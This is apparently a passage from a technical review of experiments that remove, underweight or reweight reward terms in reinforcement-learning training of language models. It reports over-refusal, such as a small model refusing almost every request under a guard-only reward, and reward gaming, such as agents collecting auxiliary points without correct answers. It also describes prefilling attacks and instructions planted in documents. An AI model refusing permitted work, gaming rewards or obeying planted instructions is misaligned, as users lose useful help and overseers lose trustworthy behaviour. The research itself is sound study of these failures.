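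The measured effect of removing a reward also depends on when training stops. With all three rewards in place, relevance rose for about 250 steps and then declined, while completeness fell and then rose, so shorter runs could have produced quite different results.

The three omissions rank in the same order by ROUGE as by the direct losses, but the gaps differ. Removing the relevance reward lowers ROUGE 5.2 times as much as removing the factuality reward, while the direct losses differ by a factor of only 1.4. ROUGE also doesn't reflect the damage to factuality: without the factuality reward, it ends at 43.18, almost exactly where it began, while the share of sentences without factual errors falls from 73.5% to 64.0%.

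Scoring error could explain some of that fall. The factuality model agreed with annotators on 77.8% of sentences, and it often misjudged sentences that heavily reworded the passages. Without the factuality reward, the policy relied less on the passages, so it may have written more such sentences. But Wu and colleagues also read the outputs and found many invented facts. Most of the factual errors that annotators had marked were in direct answers to the question, and the factuality model caught more than 80% of the errors in those answers.

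### Safety rewards in reasoning models

Newer removal experiments often use reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning can contain harmful details even if the answer is a refusal, so some developers reward the two separately. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, score four qualities of a response to a harmful request:

- whether the reasoning explicitly assesses the safety of the request;
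- whether the reasoning and the answer are free of malicious content;
- whether the reasoning and the answer agree;
- whether the answer offers useful, safe advice.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with the first three rewards removed one at a time. The table gives the drop in score from each omission, in percentage points. StrongReject and WildJailbreak test whether the model resists harmful requests, including disguised ones. BSA also tests whether the model's reasoning identifies the risk.

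| Outcome | Safety assessment removed | Non-maliciousness removed | Consistency removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 5.9 | 21.4 | 6.8 |
| WildJailbreak | 8.8 | 32.0 | 5.2 |
| BSA | 25.9 | 31.9 | 30.2 |
| MATH-500 (maths) | 0.9 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | −1.2 | −0.6 | 3.6 |

Removing the non-maliciousness reward lowers scores the most on all three safety tests. Without it, the model scores 66.4 on WildJailbreak, barely more than the 64.0 of a version with only supervised fine-tuning. The rewards for safety assessment and consistency look fairly minor on the first two tests, but removing either lowers the BSA score by more than 25 points, so a developer who tested only answers would underestimate both.

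In SAVeR², removing a reward never lowered a safety score below that of the fine-tuned version, whereas relevance and factuality did fall below the fine-tuned version's scores in the T5 experiment. The remaining rewards in SAVeR² all favour safe behaviour to some extent, while relevance and completeness conflict with each other.

The largest omission in Sun and colleagues' work is a reward for answering harmless requests that merely look dangerous. Their removal table doesn't include it because their full reward had no such term. They kept the usefulness reward in every run, yet the model trained with the full reward wrongly refused 47.7% of these requests, averaged over three tests, up from 4.7% before training. When they added harmless prompts with their own rewards, wrong refusals fell to 22.3%, while results on StrongReject and WildJailbreak each worsened by about three points. The effect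 is large, but this isn't a clean removal because the training data changed along with the reward.

In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) tested a reward that covers only the final answer. On harmful prompts, half of their full reward is for the safety of the answer and half is for the reasoning, so rewarding the answer alone amounts to removing the reasoning half. That half is the overall safety of the reasoning multiplied by a score for recognising harmful intent early. This score is 0.8 if the model first recognises the intent in the third of ten sentences, and zero if it never does.

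The effect of removing the reasoning reward depends heavily on the test. On ordinary harmful prompts, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reasoned safely 71.0% of the time without the reward and 72.8% with it. Zhou and colleagues then used an attack called prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's reasoning so that it leans towards complying. Under this attack, the model reasoned safely 57.8% of the time without the reward and 75.1% with it. Its answers, however, looked slightly safer without the reward, both on ordinary prompts (98.8% against 95.4%) and under attack (99.4% against 97.4%). Testing only the answers on ordinary prompts would have made omitting the reasoning reward look like an improvement.

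### Removing the reward for being useful

Many deployed systems pass each answer through a guard model, a classifier that estimates the probability t that the answer is unsafe, and block it if t is too high. Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, train models to avoid answers on which the guard is unsure. Their reward is

u + |t − 0.5|

where u is a helpfulness score from a separate reward model. They then trained four models again without u.

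Training with both rewards raised the helpfulness score of the smallest model, which has half a billion parameters, by 0.13, as graded by GPT-4.1. Training with the guard alone lowered the score from 2.13 to 1.40, and the model refused almost every request. The three larger models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, lost no helpfulness on average when u was missing.

The formula explains why a model could learn to refuse everything. If the guard is certain that an answer is safe, the answer gets a reward of 0.5 whether it solves the user's problem or refuses a harmless question, so the reward doesn't favour the useful answer. Ball and Haupt suggest that the smallest model lacked the capacity to optimise the reward in any other way. The larger models may have stayed helpful mainly because they were already helpful before this training.

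Model size isn't the whole explanation, though. Ball and Haupt also trained the 7-billion-parameter model against two weaker guards, again without u. Its helpfulness fell from 2.99 to 2.10 with one and from 3.02 to 2.71 with the other. Perhaps these guards gave ordinary answers lower safety scores, which would have made refusals the better way to earn reward. Ball and Haupt didn't repeat these runs with u, so it is unclear how much of the loss a helpfulness reward would have prevented.

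The averages also hide some losses. For the three larger models, helpfulness fell by 0.11 to 0.18 on openly harmful requests but held steady or rose slightly on harmless requests and jailbreak attempts. Some of that fall may be what a developer wants, since refusing a harmful request can score as unhelpful.

Documents and web pages that an AI agent reads can contain both legitimate instructions, such as formatting rules, and instructions planted by an attacker. The agent must follow the legitimate ones and refuse the others. *Identify, Classify, Act* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge model to decide whether a response followed each instruction. The policy gains reward for following legitimate instructions, loses reward for following harmful ones, and gains additional reward for using the right format.

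Four reported removals on Qwen3-4B each caused a different failure. The model refused too much without the reward for following legitimate instructions, and complied too much without the penalty for following harmful ones. Without the format reward, it still rejected harmful instructions but became much less useful. Removing the judge's signal damaged safety the most, which isn't surprising, because the judge supplies both the reward for legitimate instructions and the penalty for harmful ones.

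In a related experiment, Shi and colleagues varied the training examples instead of the reward, training on only harmful instructions, only legitimate ones, or documents containing both.

| Training examples | Harmful instructions rejected | Legitimate instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.2% | 72.5% |
| Harmful only | 92.8% | 74.8% |
| Legitimate only | 65.8% | 94.6% |
| Both in one document | 91.2% | 89.5% |

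When Shi and colleagues trained a model on harmful instructions alone, its compliance with legitimate ones rose only slightly, from 72.5% to 74.8%, so it missed most of the improvement that mixed training brought. They write that this training destroys compliance, which is stronger than their figures support. Putting both kinds of instruction in the training set but never in the same document gave 82.6% and 84.2%, so a value can be present in the reward and still be only partly learned if the examples never require the model to weigh it against another.

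### Dropping several terms at once

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter agent to answer questions by searching a document collection. The main reward was F1, which measures how closely the answer matches the correct one. Four auxiliary terms rewarded answers supported by the retrieved text and penalised excessive searches, near-duplicate queries and malformed tool calls.

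When F1 was the only reward, the agent searched far more often without becoming more accurate, and training collapsed. Verma stopped the run at around step 600. Verma argues that a single reward eventually gives all the policy's answers the same score, which leaves the policy nothing to learn from. Several unrelated rewards are unlikely to do this at the same time.

This experiment removed all four terms together, so it can't show which one mattered. Verma began to remove them individually, but the run without the reward for supported answers ran out of memory at about step 618, the run without the search penalty paused at about step 250, and the run without the penalty for duplicate queries hadn't started when the book appeared. The claim that the search penalty prevents excessive searching is plausible, but the penalty's effect still hasn't been tested separately.

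Including all five terms wasn't enough either. When Verma simply added them up, the agent learned to earn the auxiliary points without finding the right answer. By step 1,000 the training reward had climbed to about 0.50, while the share of exactly correct answers on separate test questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. The version that worked used

reward = F1 + F1 · σ(F1) · (auxiliary terms)

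so that a completely wrong answer earns nothing for good search habits. The effect of removing a term therefore depends on how the reward combines it with the others. Under the plain sum, the auxiliary terms competed with correctness, so removing one might even have helped.

### A null result without training

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Inference-Time Self-Reflection and Cost-Bounded Early Stopping*, found that removing reward terms had almost no effect on accuracy. They defined a reward with terms for correctness, efficiency, reflection and diversity, but gave these to the model as prompt instructions instead of training on them. On 100 reasoning questions, accuracy was 73% with all four terms, 75% without efficiency, 71% without reflection, 71% without diversity, and 73% with correctness alone. They conclude that no single term is essential on these questions when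 the terms are used as prompt instructions.

That conclusion is fair, but it is only weak evidence about rewards because the model's weights never changed. Omitting a value from a reward does harm because thousands of training updates push the policy towards whatever is still rewarded, and omitting a line from a prompt has no such effect. The experiment also measured only accuracy, which could stay the same even if a model became less efficient or considered fewer interpretations.

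The test was also too small to rule out a substantial effect. Each score has a 95% interval of about ±8.7 points. If removing a component had truly lowered accuracy from 73% to 63%, a standard comparison of two independent groups of 100 answers would detect the drop only about a third of the time. Detecting a true five-point drop 80% of the time would take roughly 1,300 questions per group. Yu and colleagues asked every version the same questions, which reduces the number needed if the analysis pairs the answers, but other noise remains. In their tests, single answers to the same 100 questions scored about 74% in one session and 81% in another.

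### When the remaining rewards cover the gap

Removing some rewards does very little harm, because another reward already encourages the same behaviour. The best evidence comes from constitutional AI, in which a model compares answers using written principles and a second stage of training uses those comparisons instead of human ones. Each principle then acts much like a reward dimension.

In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for redundant principles before training. For each of 185 principles collected from AI research and psychology, they asked a Llama-3-8B model to choose between two answers in each of 1,800 conversations. They then applied a method from psychological testing that groups questionnaire items people tend to answer alike, which produced six groups of principles. They used the method to select 15 principles from an existing constitution of 58. A model trained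 on those 15 kept strong results on safety benchmarks without losing ability in reasoning and maths.

So 43 of the 58 principles could be removed with little visible harm. That may not hold for a different 43, because the method selected the 15 it kept to represent the rest. The model may also have stopped following some of the omitted principles, since safety and reasoning benchmarks may not measure a narrow principle at all. And two principles that favour the same answers in a sample of conversations can favour different ones once training has changed what the model writes.

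Including a principle doesn't guarantee that the model learns it. Before training, positively worded principles, such as choosing the most reliable answer, matched human preferences better than negatively worded ones. After training, the models followed the negatively worded principles better. A constitution can therefore include a value that has little effect on behaviour. Removing that value would make little difference because the model barely learned it, even if the value is important.

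In 2023 Kundu and colleagues studied the related question of whether a few general principles can replace specific ones. According to Kyrychenko and colleagues' summary, training on a few principles about what is good for humanity produced a relatively harmless assistant, but specific principles helped to steer finer details of behaviour. A general principle seems to cover the values that a model readily connects with it, but it is a less reliable substitute for narrower values.

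Coverage can also work better in one direction than the other. Zhou and colleagues trained one version with a reward only for the overall safety of the reasoning. Under the prefilling attack, 99.4% of its answers were safe, the same share as when they rewarded answers directly. Rewarding only answers increased the share of safe reasoning much less, from 52.4% before training to 57.8%. A model that reasons towards a refusal will usually refuse, but a model can also learn to refuse after reasoning towards compliance. Part of the difference may be a ceiling effect, because 87.9% of answers were already safe before training.

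Across these experiments, a remaining reward protects a missing value when the easiest way to earn that reward also serves the value. In Ball and Haupt's experiment, the guard reward did not protect the missing value in the smallest model, because refusing was an easy way to earn that reward but was useless to the person asking.

### Limits of leave-one-out training

The most common weakness is that the reward model used in training also scores the results. A policy trained against a reward model learns to exploit its mistakes as well as to improve, so its score on that model overstates its true quality. A policy trained without that reward hasn't learned to exploit those mistakes, so comparing the two on the same model tends to overstate the direct omission cost. The scores for relevance, factuality and completeness in the T5 experiment all have this problem. Wu and colleagues asked people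 to evaluate the policy trained on all three rewards, and the results broadly agreed with the automatic scores, but they didn't do the same for the policies trained with a reward removed.

Later experiments partly fix this. Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o to score responses during training and Llama Guard to test the safety of answers. Zhou and colleagues also used different models to train and test answer safety, but they used the same judge in training and testing to decide whether a sentence of reasoning recognised harm. Their figures for safe reasoning are therefore less independent than their figures for safe answers, although the judge agreed with people 95% of the time.

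Another weakness is the small number of training runs. Two runs that differ only in their random seed can produce different scores. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of two points, the gap between two single runs has to exceed about 5.5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With three runs of each version, the gap between average scores has to exceed about 3.2 points. Ball and Haupt's significance tests account for variation between prompts but not between training runs. In the SAVeR² results, the losses from removing consistency and from removing safety assessment differ by less than a point on StrongReject, and their order reverses on WildJailbreak, so these results can't establish which omission is worse.

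Measurement also adds noise. Verma at first chose between versions of the search agent using about 36 questions per dataset, which gives a 95% interval of about ±16 points. The best version's score on one dataset fell from 66.7% to 55.6% when Verma tested it on 500 questions. Two evaluations at the larger size gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1% for the same model, and Verma hasn't resolved the discrepancy. That 7.7-point gap is larger than many of the losses above from omitting a reward.

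Removing a reward also changes the influence of the others, even if the experimenter leaves their weights alone. Several of these experiments use GRPO, a training method that generates a group of answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. It typically computes an answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces that answer, as

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

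If four independent rewards vary equally, an answer that is one standard deviation better on one of them gains 1/√4 = 0.5 in advantage. After one of the other rewards is removed, the same improvement adds 1/√3 = 0.58, or 15% more. If the removed reward had three times the standard deviation of each of the others, removing it would double their influence. Some of the measured harm from omitting a reward may therefore come from stronger optimization of the remaining rewards.

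A developer who knew a reward was missing would adjust the weights of the others to compensate. In Wu and colleagues' experiments with all three rewards, lowering the relevance weight made answers more factual, so retuning that weight might have recovered some of the loss from removing the factuality reward. Leave-one-out results with fixed weights therefore measure the effect of an unnoticed omission better than the effect of a known one.

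Finally, correlated rewards can hide the effect of removing a reward. Suppose two rewards both measure honesty, and a model scores 90 on an honesty test if it trains with either or both, but 50 if it trains with neither. Removing either one alone leaves the score at 90, which suggests that both are unnecessary, but removing both lowers it by 40 points. To find such cases, the experimenter has to remove rewards in pairs or larger groups. With one seed per run, testing every pair takes six more training runs for four rewards. For the 19 ratings in ArmoRM, it would take 171, in addition to the 19 single removals and the run with all the ratings.

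## Experiments that vary the weights

Removing a reward compares only two settings, the usual weight and zero. A weight sweep can also show how much damage occurs at the weights in between. Plotting a dimension's score against its own weight gives a dose-response curve.

### Three weights on relevance

Wu and colleagues trained three policies with different relevance weights, holding the weights on factuality and completeness at 0.5 and 0.3.

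| Relevance weight | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | ROUGE | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 48.99 | 74.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 49.93 | 98.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 48.72 | 109.6 |

The relevance reward penalises background information, so a higher weight favours short, direct answers. These answers draw less on the source passages and contain more factual errors. Wu and colleagues read the outputs for 30 questions and found this pattern in 24 of them. ROUGE is highest at the middle weight, and too much weight on relevance lowers it about as much as too little.

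Lowering the weight from 0.4 to 0.3 raised completeness by 0.370, but lowering it from 0.3 to 0.2 raised completeness by only another 0.102.

Meta's 2023 report on its Llama 2 models describes a similar dose-response study that varied the training data instead of a reward weight. Meta's researchers kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and added 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. As the share of safety examples grew, safety scores rose and the most unsafe answers disappeared, while average helpfulness stayed about the same. The model also refused more harmless requests that merely looked dangerous, which the average helpfulness score didn't reflect.

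### Why even steps in weight give uneven steps in behaviour

Jiang and colleagues derive how fast a policy moves along the Pareto front as the weight changes. For a policy that chooses among fixed answers under a KL penalty, with weight w on reward r₁ and 1 − w on reward r₂, the speed is

(1/β) · √(w² + (1 − w)²) · Var(r₁ − r₂)

where β is the strength of the penalty and the variance is over the policy's current answers. The square root only ranges from 0.71 to 1, so the variance matters most. It is large when the policy still gives a mixture of answers that favour different rewards, and close to zero once the policy has settled on one kind.

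In the earlier example of the honest and the flattering answer, with even starting odds and β = 0.1, suppose an experimenter tries eleven evenly spaced weights from 0 to 1. Eight of the eleven resulting policies are within two percentage points of always flattering or always honest. The share of honest answers rises from 12% to 88% between weights of 0.4 and 0.6. To get policies that are honest 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the time, to the nearest percent, the experimenter would need weights of about 0, 0.445, 0.5, 0.555 and 1.

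Nobody knows these weights in advance, so SURF, a method from Jiang and colleagues, estimates them during training. It starts with evenly spaced weights, trains briefly, and measures the distance between the scores of neighbouring policies. It then picks new weights that should make these distances equal, and repeats.

Jiang and colleagues tested SURF on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which they trained to summarise Reddit posts with one reward for quality and one for factual faithfulness. With evenly spaced weights, the largest gap between neighbouring policies was 5.9 times the smallest. SURF reduced this ratio to 2.9 on average, but it varied a lot between batches of 64 prompts (standard deviation 5.4). The result also depends on how the rewards are scaled, since doubling the scale of one changes which policies count as evenly spaced.

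### Interference across nine models

Lu and Jiang ran the largest study so far of weighting methods for language models. They compared nine ways of combining rewards on six datasets and nine models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, though not in every combination. Five methods combine the rewards into one number, using either fixed weights or weights that change during training. The other four compute a separate update for each reward and then combine the updates.

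They count a dimension as suffering interference if two things happen:

- its score falls from its peak by more than its usual fluctuations and by more than 15% of its range;
- at least one other dimension improves after that peak.

A dimension can meet this definition and still end far above where it started. Lu and Jiang chose the 15% threshold after seeing some of the results, but it falls in a wide gap between two groups of runs. Those that rewarded only accuracy lost at most 11% of their range, and those in the same comparison that used several rewards lost at least 23%.

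The main experiments used MATH-500, a set of maths problems, with rewards for accuracy, clarity and conciseness. Lu and Jiang trained three small models with the nine methods and with their own method, COVER, for a total of 30 runs. Interference occurred in 19 runs, and accuracy was the dimension that fell every time. Eighteen of those 19 runs were on the two Qwen2.5 models. When they repeated the experiment with GRPO, interference occurred in about two-thirds of the runs, again almost all on Qwen2.5.

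Reinforcement learning is unstable, so accuracy might have fallen even without competing rewards. To check, Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on accuracy alone. Accuracy ended at 0.535, compared with 0.359 when all three rewards were weighted equally, and it fell 0.059 from its peak instead of 0.141. Competition between the rewards therefore explains most of the fall in the three-reward run.

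The same problem appeared on other datasets under equal weights. On MBPP, a set of programming tasks, the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 0.565 to 0.424 as the programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19. On XSum, a set of news articles to summarise, coverage of the reference summary fell from 0.241 to 0.054 as summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. In the same run, the faithfulness score rose from 0.155 to 0.794. It measures how much of the summary's wording also appears in the reference, so a very short summary can easily score well.

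All three declines involve the same conciseness reward, which gives a point to any answer shorter than the average of all answers so far in training. That average falls as answers get shorter, so the reward keeps favouring even shorter ones. Maths answers ended at 113 tokens when training used all three rewards, compared with 505 when it used accuracy alone. Much of the interference in this study may therefore come from one badly designed reward that cuts out the working a correct answer needs. The study also provides little evidence about safety, because its harmlessness score comes from a classifier for toxic language and was already 0.999 before training.

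More sophisticated weighting didn't reliably solve the problem. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) reports that PAMA, one of the nine methods, did better than a fixed weighted sum on tasks such as writing long, positive film reviews. In Lu and Jiang's tests, however, PAMA failed to learn the maths task with either base model. PAMA reinforces an answer only by its smallest advantage across the rewards, and not at all if the answer is no better than expected on even one of them. A correct, clear answer that is slightly too long therefore gets no reinforcement, which may explain the failure.

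### Why the same weights harm one model and not another

The same rewards had very different effects on different models. Among the larger models, Qwen2.5-7B-Base fell from a peak accuracy of 0.67 to 0.51, and Ministral-8B fell from 0.74 before training to 0.51. Qwen3-8B-Base rose from 0.31 to 0.80 on MATH-500, and its answers became clearer and shorter.

Lu and Jiang's explanation is based on how steeply the combined reward rises towards the best answer. In their bound, this slope is proportional to p/(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives that answer. This factor is 99 times as large at p = 50% as at p = 1%. The slope is also smaller if the best answer has a low combined score, or if the updates from its individual tokens partly cancel. When the slope is too small, training can stall at answers that satisfy only the easy rewards, such as short, neatly formatted answers that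 are wrong.

This is plausible but hard to test, because the quantities in the bound require too much computation for real models. Starting accuracy is clearly a poor substitute for them: Ministral started with more than twice the accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base, but its accuracy still fell. The bound depends on the probability of answers that are correct, clear and short all at once. Answer lengths fit this account loosely. Qwen3-8B-Base ended with answers of about 650 tokens, while the four other large models, all of which lost accuracy, ended at about 100.

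A common test for conflict between two rewards is whether their updates point in opposite directions. Lu and Jiang ran this test on three models and found almost no opposition, so it would have missed the problem.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* that Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B lost accuracy whenever their answers got shorter. They suggest that pretraining had already brought these models close to their limit, or that the models lacked the capacity to learn every objective. In either case, a weight's success on one model is poor evidence that it will work on another.

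### Raising a weight during training

COVER tries to prevent interference by watching the covariance that the local law identifies as the cause of each dimension's next change. For each dimension, it tracks a running average c of the covariance between the reward and how strongly the update reinforces each answer. If c is below a target c*, COVER raises the weight:

log weight ← log weight + rate × (c* − c)

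If c is at or above the target, the weight stays the same. COVER never lowers a weight directly, though a dimension's share of the total falls when other weights rise.

On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, targets of up to 0.15 made no real difference. With a target of 0.40, accuracy's share of the total weight rose from 33% to 74% during training. Final accuracy rose from 0.358 to 0.435, and the drop from peak accuracy shrank from 0.149 to 0.101, but answers lengthened from 116 to 189 tokens. On MBPP, COVER reduced the drop in the pass rate from 0.141 to 0.090, but also made answers less concise.

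On XSum, COVER did not improve final coverage, which was 0.053 with it and 0.054 without it. Coverage fell by nearly half in the first ten steps, when COVER had raised coverage's share of the weight only from 33% to 35%. Coverage fell again near step 100, when its share was 40%. The share reached 68% by the end, but by then the model was writing summaries of a few words, and a higher weight on coverage does little if the model hardly ever produces a longer summary to reward.

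The signal is also unreliable. For XSum coverage, only 1.9% of training prompts had a negative covariance, and the average was slightly positive even as coverage collapsed. On the 7-billion-parameter model, only the lowest target tested, 0.10, helped reliably.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the covariance. On MATH-500, the successful targets were so high that accuracy never reached them, so COVER raised the accuracy weight at every step. A fixed high weight might have worked as well, but Lu and Jiang don't report that comparison for MATH-500. They do compare COVER with fixed weights on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. Holding the weights at COVER's averages gave slightly worse instruction following (0.676 against COVER's 0.714) but a higher helpfulness score (0.764 against 0.729).

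### Policies that no fixed weights can reach

If the Pareto front has a dent, no weighted sum selects the policies inside it. Suppose a model can give three answers, scored for honesty and pleasantness:

- a blunt answer scores (1, 0);
- a flattering answer scores (0, 1);
- a tactful answer scores (0.4, 0.4).

The tactful answer gets a weighted sum of 0.4 at any weights, while the better of the blunt and flattering answers always gets at least 0.5. Without a KL penalty, a sweep over the weights would therefore switch from the blunt answer to the flattering one at a weight of 0.5, and it would never select the tactful answer, however closely spaced the weights were. Multiplying the scores would select the tactful answer, because its product is 0.16 and the other two products are 0.

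Researchers disagree about how often this matters for language models. Lu and colleagues argue that training a neural network easily produces such dents. However, a policy that gives the blunt answer half the time and the flattering answer the other half averages 0.5 on both dimensions, which beats the tactful policy. If policies can mix answers freely, the front of average scores has no dents, which is why Jiang and colleagues can prove that weights reach all of it. But a user who receives only one answer may well prefer the tactful answer to a random choice between the other two, and average scores don't capture that preference.

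In *ParetoHqD*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) choose training examples by their distance from a line rather than by a weighted sum of scores. They plot each example by its scores and draw the line from the point where every score is at its maximum, in a direction set by the weights. From the examples near the Pareto front, they take the 100 closest to the line and fine-tune Llama-2 7B on them. A second round of fine-tuning uses examples that the fine-tuned models generate.

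To test the effect of a dent in the Pareto front, one experiment used a subset of a helpfulness and harmlessness dataset built to have one. Choosing examples by weighted sum picked none from the dent, while choosing by direction picked some. This confirms that weighted sums miss the dent when choosing individual examples, but it doesn't establish that the front formed by trained policies' average scores has dents too.

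Gu and colleagues also blame weighted sums for collapsed text, meaning endless repetition or answers of a few words. Between 31% and 50% of answers collapsed under four of the five rival methods they tested, compared with 7% under theirs. But in a control that used the same small number of examples, 6.7% of answers collapsed when they chose the examples by weighted sum and 6.1% when they chose them by direction. Nearly all of the improvement therefore seems to come from training on a few high-scoring examples, not from avoiding weighted sums.

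### How much behaviour changes with the weights

Large changes in weight sometimes have very little effect. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 with accuracy weights of 0.5, 0.334 and 0.25, splitting the rest equally between conciseness and clarity. With GRPO, accuracy was 0.832, 0.832 and 0.837. With two other training algorithms, it also varied by 0.02 or less. However, each figure averages only the checkpoints on a run's Pareto front. This excludes checkpoints that were worse on every objective and may hide a decline late in training.

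They then let the weights change during training, giving more weight to rewards whose updates were large and helped the other rewards. The weight on conciseness quickly fell to about 0.2, yet with GRPO the answers averaged 650 tokens, compared with 831 to 861 with fixed weights. Accuracy was about the same. The model learned conciseness easily and needed little weight on it afterward, so the final weights alone don't explain the shorter answers.

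Lu and Jiang's sweep on IFEval contains a different surprise. Its helpfulness reward is just a word count, capped at 150 words.

| Weight on helpfulness | Weight on following instructions | Weight on conciseness | Helpfulness | Following instructions | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0.904 |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.954 | 0.626 | 0.923 |
| 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.993 | 0.612 | 0.957 |

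Conciseness appears to improve as its weight falls, even though more answers reached 150 words, as measured by the helpfulness score. The conciseness score compares each answer with the average length in that policy's own training run, so a long-winded policy can score well with answers slightly shorter than its own average. A sweep needs outcome measures that are comparable across weights.

*Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) studies how few policies are enough to serve every possible set of weights. Suppose two sets of weights differ by at most δ on each dimension, and R is the largest sum of absolute average rewards across dimensions that any policy can reach. Switching from one set to the other then changes any policy's weighted total by at most δR. The best policy for the first set is therefore within 2δR of the best possible total for the second, because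 its total can fall by at most δR and any other policy's can rise by at most δR.

Their method, PALM, uses bounds like this one to skip training runs that can't add much. On four tasks, three to six policies were enough to cover grids of 13 to 14,911 sets of weights within the chosen tolerances. In one example, they asked a model whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. The answer was almost the same whether the second of two rewards had half the weight or all of it, but clearly different when that reward's weight was about 0.3.

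The weights can still matter when the portfolio is small, because a policy can be nearly optimal for a set of weights and still fail completely on one value. Suppose honesty has a weight of 0.49 and pleasing the user 0.51. Without a KL penalty, the best policy always flatters. If the weights are swapped, that policy scores 0.49, only 0.02 below the best possible, even though it is never honest.

The same caution applies to Kim and colleagues' most relevant result for omissions. They chose four of the 19 ArmoRM ratings, built five policies using only those, and then judged the policies with random weights on all 19. The policies did only moderately worse than when judged on the four. Some of the 15 omitted ratings probably overlap with the four, but each rating also had an average weight of only about 5%, so a severe loss on one of them would barely have lowered the weighted score.

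### Is underweighting milder than omission?

In one narrow sense, it has to be. Suppose training always finds the best policy, and only the weight on dimension k changes. Let r(w) be the average reward on k at weight w, and S(w) everything else in the objective, including the KL penalty. The best policy at each weight does at least as well there as the best policy at the other, so

w·r(w) + S(w) ≥ w·r(w′) + S(w′)

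w′·r(w′) + S(w′) ≥ w′·r(w) + S(w)

Adding these gives (w − w′)(r(w) − r(w′)) ≥ 0, so the reward on k never rises when its weight falls, and it is lowest when the weight is zero. The proof doesn't cover other dimensions, real quality as opposed to reward, or training that stops early.

Wu and colleagues' sweep and removal experiment together give a rough test. The two experiments use different sets of questions, so the table compares each policy with the policy trained at a weight of 0.3 and scored on the same questions.

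| Outcome | Change when relevance weight falls to 0.2 | Change when it falls to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | −0.088 | −0.267 |
| Factuality | +0.044 | −0.054 |
| Completeness | +0.102 | +0.476 |
| ROUGE | −1.21 | −5.77 |
| Average length | +11.0 | +77.6 |

Relevance falls almost in proportion to the weight, with no sign of a sudden drop at zero. ROUGE and length change faster as the weight approaches zero. Cutting the weight by a third causes about a fifth of the total loss in ROUGE. Factuality rises after the first cut but ends below its original level once the relevance reward is removed, so a developer who extrapolated from the first cut would wrongly expect removal to make answers more factual.

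Lu and Jiang's single-reward runs show what happens to accuracy when its weight is zero, though each run drops two rewards at once. Accuracy ended at 0.134 when they rewarded only clarity and at zero when they rewarded only conciseness, compared with 0.359 under equal weights. So underweighting accuracy again did less harm than omitting it. Clarity depended much less on having its own reward, reaching 0.893 when they rewarded only accuracy, compared with 0.992 with all three rewards.

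Underweighting a value can cause most of the loss that omitting it would. On XSum, coverage had a third of the total weight and still lost 78% of its starting value, so removing its reward could have lowered the score by at most another 0.054. But halving the weight on accuracy made almost no difference to Qwen3-8B. Experimenters can predict little from the size of a weight cut unless they also know the model and the competing rewards.

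Few sweeps test the comparison directly. Wu and colleagues and the IFEval sweep went no lower than a weight of 0.2, and Lu and colleagues no lower than 0.25. Jiang and colleagues, Gu and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, and Meta's data study all include a weight of zero, but the first three focus on how well a set of policies covers the Pareto front. When they sweep two rewards whose weights add up to one, setting one weight to zero also raises the other to one.

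## Experiments that vary training pressure and capability

An incomplete reward may do little harm when a weak policy is trained on it briefly, but much more when the policy is stronger or trained for longer. To measure this, researchers keep the incomplete reward fixed and vary the size of the policy, the amount of training, or what the policy can observe and do.

### Nine faulty rewards

The best-known early experiment is by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They used four simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules during COVID-19, playing the Atari game Riverraid, and giving insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. They wrote a true reward for each task and nine faulty versions in total, trained policies on the faulty versions, and scored them on the true reward. The policies were small networks,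 not language models, and the largest had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the task.

Two of the nine rewards omit a value. One epidemic reward counts public health and the economy but not political cost, and the diabetes reward counts medical risk but not the cost of treatment. The table regroups all nine by what is wrong with them.

| Fault | Rewards | Lowered the true reward | Did so suddenly |
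|---|---|---|---|
| Omission (political cost, treatment cost) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Underweighting (acceleration, lane changes, health cost, smooth movement) | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong measure (speed for commute time, survival without shooting for game score) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Partial coverage (speed near the merge only) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 5 | 4 |

Both rewards that omitted a value did harm, but of the four that underweighted a value, only the one for lane changes did. This is weak evidence that omission is worse. If the three harmful cases had fallen at random among the six rewards, they would have included both omissions 20% of the time. The rewards also concern different values, so no value was tested both omitted and underweighted.

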